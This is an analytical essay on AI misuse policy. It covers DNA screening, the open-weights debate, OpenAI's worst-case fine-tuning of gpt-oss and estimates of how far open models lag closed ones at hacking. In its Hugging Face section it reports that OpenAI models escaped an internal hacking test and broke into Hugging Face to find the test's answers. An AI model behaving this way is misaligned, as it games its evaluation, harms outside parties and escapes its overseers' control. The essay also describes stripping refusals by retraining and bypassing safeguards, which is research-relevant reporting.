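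OpenAI's pledge in September was far larger: $1 billion for water utilities, grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and non-profits, at first in the United States. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* reported that the pledge consists of subsidised access to OpenAI's own security tools, with training and technical support. A utility can't use a subsidised account to replace an obsolete controller or hire another engineer. A pilot that makes up a smaller part of the plan may fit its needs better. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* reported that the pilot gives hands-on help to a first group of public bodies and water systems, through an organisation that already shares threat warnings with thousands of public agencies.

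The non-profit OpenAI Foundation makes grants, which recipients can spend more freely. In *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026), Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder and the foundation's head of AI resilience, wrote that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million for biological defence, cyberdefence, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people, so only part of that sum addresses misuse. The foundation also expects to put $25 billion into resilience and medical research "in the years ahead", but does not say how it will divide the money.

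Public funding is harder to find. CSIS was still asking Congress to pay for work by local utilities, small businesses and open-source projects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) described efforts to build resilience as "uneven and largely untested" and the increase in funding as preliminary. Large pledges have followed, but the efforts remain largely untested, because none of these programmes has yet been shown to reduce the harm from attacks.

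DNA synthesis is further along. Suppliers that make DNA for laboratories can screen each order by comparing it with a list of dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains a policy the White House issued on November 5, 2026. Laboratories that take federal life-science money will have to buy from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

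Suppliers pay for most of this screening, and the policy puts careful suppliers at a disadvantage. It doesn't cover privately funded buyers, so a firm that sells only to them can skip the checks and charge less. This helps explain why leaders of DNA synthesis companies joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in asking for a law in June 2026, as described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would cover every supplier that sells to US customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Congress had passed neither this bill nor the competing House bill when the new policy appeared. Even NIST's duties under the policy depend on whether funds are available.

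The history of US nucleic acid screening suggests that adapting within a buffer of months would be hard. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and describes what followed as a progression of reactive steps. The new rules come fully into force in October 2027, 25 years after the poliovirus synthesis.

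### Harms that allow no practice

Adaptation usually relies on learning from failures. A bank that loses money to a new fraud changes its checks, which makes the next attempt harder. But an engineered pandemic could kill millions before anyone had improved the safeguards. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some harms may be irreversible even if the failure to stop them is brief.

One reply is that people can learn from tests instead of disasters. In 2025, researchers found in computer-based tests that screening software missed some protein sequences redesigned by AI. They didn't show that the designs would be dangerous, but the screening companies distributed fixes before the study appeared, as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts. Kapoor and Narayanan want more such testing by trusted experts. But tests find only the gaps that somebody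 thinks to look for, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names preparing for unknown incidents as the main challenge for work on resilience.

Screening also has to succeed almost every time. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out that a system could work 99.9% of the time and still fail catastrophically if one competent attacker found the gap. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, where a purely American rule would not apply.

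The targets that biosecurity advocates have set are well below 99.9%. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, hope that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen orders and customers, and that 90% will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose the world only just meets these targets, and the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen. Then 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of suppliers would stop a dangerous order, and a buyer who chose one at random would get through 28% of the time. If nobody followed up refused orders, the chance of at least one success in three independent attempts would be

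$$1 - 0.72^3 \approx 63\%$$

If the first refusal led to an arrest, the attacker's chance of obtaining the DNA would stay at 28%. Reporting refused orders to the police therefore matters about as much as refusing them, and so does keeping attackers from learning which suppliers are lax, as Monrad and colleagues want to do. These figures are not the chance of a pandemic, because an attacker with the DNA would still need equipment, other materials and practical skill that is hard to learn from text.

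The better answer to the objection is to build defences at the end of the chain that work against a pathogen nobody has seen before. Zaremba prioritises these, including protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and early detection of outbreaks. Hospitals can use them against natural diseases, and so get some of the practice that an engineered attack wouldn't allow. But these defences limit a pandemic after it has begun, and people would die while they took effect.

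Preparation alone is a weak policy against this kind of harm, and the modest delay that Toner supports matters more here. There are also specific measures to wait for: a screening law that covers every buyer, a similar rule in China, and enough protective equipment to keep essential workers at their jobs.

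## The case for releasing models openly

Delaying a model's release keeps it from everyone, including the people who would use it well. Supporters of open weights think those people lose a great deal, while determined criminals lose very little because they find another model. In July 2026, more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, signed an open letter supporting open weights, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*.

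Many of the signatories have something to gain. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* points out that Nvidia does well when many customers train and run models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips. Hugging Face has built its business around open models. Anthropic, which didn't sign, sells hosted access, so there are commercial interests on both sides.

### Owning a model

Someone who runs a downloaded model doesn't have to send private data to the developer or follow its changing rules. Astral Codex Ten describes open weights as the only way for users to truly own an AI, and suggests that owning one's AI could one day separate "free yeomen" from "corporate serfs". The essay is neutral on banning open weights, and its author doubts they can last in the long run.

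Hosted access can also end overnight. The US order of June 2026 against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed reports that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards on cyber tasks (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). A foreign company that used Fable to check invoices would have lost access along with the hackers. No government can switch off a copy of an open model that the company already has on its own servers.

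Owners can also adapt a model. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* describes how Ben Affleck used open-weight models based on his own dataset for a film project. The institute thinks government restrictions on open models currently threaten innovation and liberty more than the models threaten security. This argument is persuasive for uses such as films and invoices, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should publish a model that can help attack a water plant.

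Another argument for open release is that it lowers prices. Any company with servers can offer an open-weight model to customers, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains that competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The bank Revolut says its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*.

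Open weights let researchers examine and modify a model directly. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert distinguishes them from open source, which adds the training data and code. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) classes most of the best-known families, including Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM, as open-weight. Researchers can run experiments on these models but can't repeat their training or trace a strange behaviour back to the data that caused it.

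Another argument for open release is that it spreads power. If only a few firms or states hold the strongest models, everyone else depends on their goodwill. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw called "responsible openness" of AI models essential for India and the Global South. Open release reduces this dependence less than its supporters sometimes suggest, because it lets others use a finished model but doesn't give them the ability to build the next one. Chinese companies make most of the popular open models, so a country that switches from ChatGPT to Qwen still relies on a foreign developer for improvements, though it can keep the version it has.

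### Defenders locked out

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) makes the case for openness with respect to cyberattack, the risk that most worries critics. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check software before releasing it. He expects AI to help defenders more because skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation by traditional methods. He wants hosted models to be widely available with monitoring, and American developers to release more open models. He offers his argument as a hypothesis, and his main evidence is that attackers haven't transformed their operations in the few years since AI became good at deceiving people.

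An attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave supporters of openness a much more vivid example. Over several days, autonomous AI agents broke into the company's internal systems, accessed some of its datasets and took several credentials. Staff wanted to use AI to analyse the log of the attackers' actions, which held more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried hosted frontier models, but the analysis required submitting real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they couldn't tell an investigator from an intruder. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

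The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers. Work that would usually take days took hours, and the credentials in the log never left the company. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," Clem Delangue, the chief executive, told Forlini.

The attackers turned out to be closed models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse cyber tasks for the test. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter to readers of an AI newsletter, presents the incident as the reverse of some frontier developers' story that open models are dangerous and closed ones are safe.

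The letter is right that a closed model is not automatically under control, and that safeguards can fail a legitimate defender when help is most needed. But GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face's staff understand the attack only after the company's monitoring system, which also uses AI, had detected it. Few hospitals or water companies could have set up a large model during an emergency. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its models for cyber work. If Hugging Face had joined such a programme earlier, it might have avoided the refusals, though it would still have had to send stolen credentials to an outside company.

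Hugging Face advised defenders to prepare for attacks by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves, and said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Any judgement about releasing models openly also depends on how often they help attackers, which one incident can't show.

### Marginal risk

In 2024 Kapoor and several co-authors argued that assessors should measure an open model's marginal risk, which is the risk its release adds beyond that of the substitutes already available (summarised in Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). They traced both the benefits and the harms of open models to the fact that users can customise them and developers can hardly monitor them.

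An assessor who takes this approach has to answer several questions:

1. What is the threat? "Cybercrime" is too vague, while "fraud crews writing to pensioners in Finnish" is specific enough to study.
2. How much of this harm can the same people already do with search engines, hosted models and older open models?
3. How much of it do existing defences, such as spam filters and bank checks, already stop?
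4. How much more could these people do with the new model, and what is the evidence?
5. How hard would it be to defend against the addition?
6. Which assumptions does the answer depend on, and how uncertain are they?

Suppose a fraud crew using the best existing tools fools 20 people in every 10,000, and with the new model it would fool 21. The new model would be used in 21 frauds, but its marginal risk would be one extra fraud. If the existing tools had fooled only five people, the marginal risk would be 16. Showing that the model can write a convincing letter isn't enough to tell these cases apart, because it answers only part of the fourth question.

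Even if a hosted model is as capable as an open one, criminals may find it a poor substitute because the provider can monitor and close their accounts. An assessor who counts the hosted model as a full substitute will underestimate the risk of releasing the open one.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI attempted an unusually thorough comparison of this kind before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often their models refused dangerous requests, but people can retrain an open-weight model after downloading it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested what gpt-oss could do after someone had tried to make it dangerous.

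The researchers imagined an attacker with real expertise and a computing budget of over a million dollars, who could retrain an existing model but couldn't build one as good from scratch. They trained a model to stop refusing requests, and trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They compared these with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's own hosted model, o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

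Retraining improved gpt-oss a good deal in biology. On OpenAI's own tests, the retrained model was generally the most capable of the open models, but it beat o3 on only one test, by one point. On most of the tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the version OpenAI planned to release. In further tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

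The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. It scored below o3 on every test, and neither model succeeded in the simulated networks without hints. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon, rather than from a lack of security knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. The comparison probably overstates the marginal risk of gpt-oss, because they didn't give the rival open models the same dangerous training, and those models would probably have scored higher with it. But the training data was limited and the tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss too. OpenAI was also judging its own product, with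 outside testing only in biology.

The result describes models as they were in 2025. Their weakness at long tasks did much to limit their danger as hackers, and newer models have overcome much of that weakness. Wallace and colleagues also warned that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, since a series of small increases in risk could still add up to a dangerous level.

### No way to take it back

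After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it. It could do this because it had never published the weights. If someone had discovered a dangerous use of gpt-oss a month after its release, OpenAI could only have asked people to stop using the model.

The safeguards built into an open model are also easy to remove. Wallace and colleagues reduced gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without damaging its general abilities, and they note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many other open models. OpenAI had also cut some of the biological material in gpt-oss's training data by about half to limit the model's knowledge of it, but the model did about as well on biology tests as a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut.

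Supporters mostly accept this. Saxe writes that removing the safety training can make open models more useful to attackers than closed ones. The safeguards still have some value, because an impulsive teenager may give up after a refusal where a professional criminal would not. But when someone discovers a new trick for getting around them, the developer can't update the copies that people have already downloaded. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post, argues that nearly all the defences proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, assume that bad actors don't have the weights.

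Releasing a model's weights cannot be undone, so it calls for more caution beforehand, and some advocates of openness have built this into their proposals. The Manhattan Institute wants American developers to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, but only after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. In return, the developers would get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats. Anthropic has said it supports open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities. The two positions are closer than the public argument suggests. They differ on how much danger an evaluator should accept in an openly released model.

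### Lambert's second thoughts

Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is one of the most persistent advocates of open models. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, he responded with *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. Even so, he found the prospect of an open model as capable as Mythos harder to dismiss than earlier scares, which concerned more hypothetical dangers.

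That autumn he went further, writing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He argued that GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level of capability, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of change. He thought a leak of Mythos would have caused more cyber incidents, but by accelerating existing trends rather than suddenly increasing risk. Others predicted unprecedented harm from current open models, a testable claim that he expected to prove wrong.

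A rush of disclosures of critical software flaws, "Black October", followed within weeks. On October 25, Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand discussed whether they had been wrong in part of a podcast, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*. Lambert (2026) gave a fuller answer five days later in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by his argument but wrote that he was "nervous about it" and that he is not a cybersecurity expert.

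Critics had told him that nobody serious predicted a true disaster, so he first checked whether he had been fair to his opponents. He found that the podcaster Rob Wiblin had used the words "actual disaster" about Mythos reaching criminals or hostile states, and that Anthropic had warned that the fallout "could be severe". He thought the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of "chaos" was more reasonable. He wrote that the chaos had so far been confined to people who run large digital products, but that this could change.

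Lambert then separated two outcomes that his earlier post had blurred. Technology companies might have to work much harder to keep everyone safe, or public infrastructure might stop working. He saw plenty of evidence for the first, including overstretched emergency response teams, which he read as a sign that the system was working. He gave little weight to a new security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, because that industry has always suffered hacks. He also discussed an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to find a flaw in the Firefox browser that could have let a malicious website take files from a visitor's computer. He thought the consequences could be serious, but stressed that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack.

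His main concession was that he should have defined "fine". He also wrote that he should have given more credit to the people in AI safety who had calmly predicted a period of instability. He now expects the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works. "Fine" may still be a fair description to someone who already expected turbulence, but it understates the trouble to anyone else. He believes people are good at muddling through, and described his view as closer to the idea that open models provide balance.

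This revision changes tone and definition more than policy, and the October evidence doesn't clearly justify a larger change. A count of disclosed flaws includes those that defenders found first, and it doesn't show whether anyone used an open model to find them. The comparison with April is the weaker part of his argument, because GLM-5.3 came out in August, after selected companies had spent about four months using Mythos to look for flaws in their own software. That work had barely begun in April, so GLM-5.3's quiet first month doesn't show how an open release of Mythos would have turned out then.

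## How fast capabilities spread, and how well this can be forecast

Lambert assumed that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Others who tested GLM-5.3 judged it to be further behind. Much of the disagreement comes from how they measure the capability lag, the time between a frontier model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. Researchers have measured the lag most carefully for hacking, and most of their estimates for 2026 fall between four and seven months.

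### AISI's study

The fullest public account is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models that appeared to be the strongest open-weight models at hacking when they were released. It then looked for closed models that had performed about equally well and counted the months between the release dates.

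The models first attempted 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. AISI graded the tasks by who could normally do them. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (a token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than a word). At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

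AISI also tested whether the models could sustain a long attack. It used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines where an attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which is slightly less than seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

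AISI used these results to estimate a lag of 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had given a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed.

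AISI lists several limits of its study. It made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underrates them slightly. It treats the long attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. The simulated networks have no defenders on duty and no penalty for setting off alarms. The study covers only hacking, so it doesn't measure the lag in biology, the field that most worries advocates of restriction.

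### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the autumn tests

Within weeks, Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, launched a stronger open model, Kimi K3. It launched on July 16, 2026, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights by July 27. AISI tested it with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it clearly better than GLM-5.2 and far below the best American models.

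On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had done so six and seven times. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone directed it to do so and gave it access to the network.

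They also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. A model scores higher the further it gets from triggering a flaw towards taking control of the program. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On average, the American models achieved the worst outcome for a victim, the ability to run any code on the target, on 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

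In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks of further safety work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.ai's own results, in which GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at exploiting them. Outside testers rated it lower. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), NIST called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, but placed it about four months behind the leading American systems. The security research firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 long attack scenarios at least once. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had recorded none for GLM-5.2. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment.

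Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the group's findings, estimates a longer lag for GLM-5.3, of 6 to 7 months on its index of hacking ability as of October 2026. On its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests to measure general ability, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average lag at three months.

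| Who measured | What they measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking, open models of January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, 70 short tasks, mid-2026 | 4–5 months |
| AISI | "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, early 2026 | 4 months |
| NIST, reported by AsiaOne | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

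Two tests in November made the gap look smaller still. The evaluation company Vals built two simulated corporate networks and reported its results to Wired. In the easier test, the models had to get into one company through its public website. In the harder one, they had to break into one company to reach another. A version of GPT-6 Sol that OpenAI offers only to vetted partners met 81% of the goals and a DeepSeek model met 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian account of the Wired article. The-geek.ru, a Russian technology site, describes these percentages as averages over the two tests. In the harder test, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's met 21. If both tests count equally, DeepSeek's model must have scored slightly higher in the easier one, at about 78% to 75%.

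In the other test, the Israeli security firm A Security planted 14 flaws in each of a set of purpose-built web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, more than any of the five closed models, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported.

### Why the estimates differ

Task length explains much of this. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven behind on the long attack, and Irregular also saw it finish the early stages of long scenarios and then fail. A small difference in reliability on single steps can become a large difference over a whole attack. If an attack requires 32 consecutive steps with no retries, a model that succeeds at each step 98% of the time completes it in 52% of attempts, while a model that succeeds 95% of the time completes it in only 19%.

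A Security removed most of this difficulty in its test. Its own software ran the attack with four cooperating agents, and each model followed up the same list of 100 leads. Someone can get more out of an open model than AISI's long attack suggests, but can't count on this without such software. The closed models in A Security's test came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and did not include Mythos.

Training also affects how well a model can hack. Z.ai deliberately had GLM-5.3 practise hacking in controlled environments. Kimi K3 does much better on general tests than on hacking, possibly because Moonshot gave it less of this practice. The Decoder suggests another possible reason. A US official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable, and those answers would contain little about advanced attacks because Anthropic's filters block such requests. If this is right,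 the filters also slow the spread of hacking ability through distillation (training one model on another's answers), but nobody outside Moonshot has confirmed how it trained Kimi K3.

The comparison also depends on whether the tester leaves safeguards on. AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. GLM-5.3 refused none of the attacks in Irregular's tests. For a criminal without special access, the best open model may already be more useful than a closed model that scores far higher.

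Vals measured a difference of eight percentage points between two current models, not a lag in months. Converting the difference into a lag would require running older closed models through the same networks. The difference is also rough, because it comes from only two networks.

### Falling prices

An attempt in Vals's networks cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. In A Security's test, each confirmed flaw cost 81 cents with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $9.54 to $31.85 with the closed models. The open-weight GLM-5.3 cost $10.49, slightly more than the cheapest closed model, so open weights don't guarantee a low price. These figures leave out part of the cost of a full scan.

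In *LLM Inference Prices Have Fallen Rapidly but Unequally Across Tasks*, Cottier, Snodin and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. They doubted that the fastest declines, which were recent, would last. A planner who picked one of these rates could be wrong about next year's price by a factor of a hundred.

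Training costs fall more slowly, through better hardware and algorithms. The nine-month halving time that Pilz and colleagues used for algorithms came from image recognition. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computation needed to reach a set performance halved about every eight months. Their plausible range was 5 to 14 months, which means the computation needed fell by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 each year.

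In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) challenged the usual reading of that estimate, which implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main innovations on small models and added others from the literature, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. On their account, progress for small models has been much slower than people assumed. A university group or a criminal gang with a modest budget would then gain less from better algorithms than a frontier developer, and the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe would be weaker.

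Yet some followers have cut training computation much faster than any of these rates predict. In Epoch AI's table of models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, within two points of GPT-5, which had come out less than six months earlier. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 took about one-eleventh of the computation used to train GPT-5. If the computation needed halves every eight months, an elevenfold saving should take about 28 months. Kimi K2.5 also took about one eighty-sixth of the computation used for xAI's Grok 4, which scored slightly lower. Epoch AI considers its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. Even with a wide margin of error, Moonshot would still be well ahead of the trend.

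Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power keep up with them. They can invent better methods, but the leaders also have talented researchers, and more computing power for experiments. They can copy published or leaked ideas. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, and several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But the leaders can copy their ideas too. They can also distil a frontier model, which means training their own model on its outputs. The essay tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the computation needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, probably less than tenfold, and by more for someone who wants only a narrow skill, as attackers often do.

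### Downloadable and usable

A model that anyone can download may still be too big for most people to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026). Even heavily compressed, to half a byte per parameter, its weights would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. A top gaming card holds 32 gigabytes, so storing the model would take 44 of them, and running it would take more. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B, which has 31 billion parameters, needs under 16 gigabytes at the same compression and fits on one card.

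In August 2025, Epoch AI found that small models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models released no more than a year earlier. That lag is shorter than the couple of years in Toner's gaming laptop example. However, the finding is based on standard tests, and small models can do better on those than in actual use.

Small models trained on a large model's answers come closer to matching it on some tasks than on others. DeepSeek trained smaller models on answers from its large reasoning model, R1, and Epoch AI's essay gives the results. On a set of mathematics problems, R1 scored 97% and a model with 7 billion parameters scored 93%. On difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 49%, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 34%. None of these tests involves hacking, but the results are a reason to doubt that a model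 small enough to run on a laptop will soon do everything that Kimi K3 can.

Most users don't need their own hardware, because they can rent an open model from a hosting company by the token. AISI's estimate of $46 for a long attack run with GLM-5.2 is a rental price. The host could in principle monitor customers, as OpenAI or Anthropic does, but customers who dislike its rules can move to another host that runs the same model. Anyone who wants complete privacy has to buy or rent whole machines. For the largest models this is still expensive. A state or a successful ransomware gang can easily afford it, but most teenagers can't.

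### Why businesses are slower

Legitimate organisations take much longer to start regularly using a model than to get access to it. Narayanan and Kapoor explained why in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the essay Thompson was arguing with. They separate the invention of a method, which moves at the speed of AI research, from two slower stages in which people build products on the method, and workers and firms gradually change their habits to use those products.

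The electric motor is a historical example of slow adoption. Factory owners who swapped a central steam engine for a central electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the factory floor and trained workers differently, which took roughly 40 years. In medicine and other dangerous work, the pace of adoption also depends on proof that a tool is safe. A widely sold program for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

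Adoption figures can mislead if they count everyone who has tried a product. In a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but most used it rarely, so it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since then. Some firms make changes quickly when the change is easy. Revolut could switch 2,000 engineers to Chinese models because they were already using AI to write code and only had to change supplier.

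Slow business adoption is good evidence about how AI will affect the economy. Attackers face few of the obstacles that slow businesses down, so it is weak evidence about crime. Forecasters shouldn't use the pace at which offices adopt software to predict when a capability will be available.

### How forecasters date a capability

The simplest way to forecast when open models will have a capability is to take the date when a frontier model first showed it and add the measured lag. This assumes that open developers will reproduce a sudden jump as quickly as small improvements.

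In an invented example, the best closed model scores 50 in January, 52 in March and 70 in April. An open model reaches 52 in August, so the lag is five months. If the open model then improves by one point a month, it scores 56 in December. The closed models passed 56 in April, so the lag has grown to eight months. It will keep growing by a month every month until an open model reproduces the jump. A researcher who measured the lag in August could not have predicted this from the lag alone.

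Another approach works from the cost of training. If a capability costs $C$ to train today, an actor can spend $B$, and the cost falls by a factor of $r$ each year, the wait in years is

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln r}$$

If the price performance of hardware doubles every two years and algorithms improve at the rates that Ho and colleagues consider plausible, the cost of a capability falls each year by a factor $r$ of between about 2.6 and 7.5. An actor with $1 million would then have to wait between 2.3 and 4.9 years to afford a capability that costs $100 million today. This wait is far longer than the lags AISI and Epoch AI measured, because it covers only independent reproduction. The calculation would become more useful if developers stopped publishing the weights of their best models.

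Expert judgement can account for things that neither calculation includes, such as export controls or a developer's change of mind. But it is hard to check, because outsiders can measure only the models that developers let people use. In June 2026, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios that Chinese developers might have very good models they hadn't released.

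### Mythos Preview plus four to seven months

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. An open model should match Mythos Preview's hacking ability between August and November 2026, based on AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months for the lag. The older figure of 6 to 10 months would have given October 2026 to February 2027.

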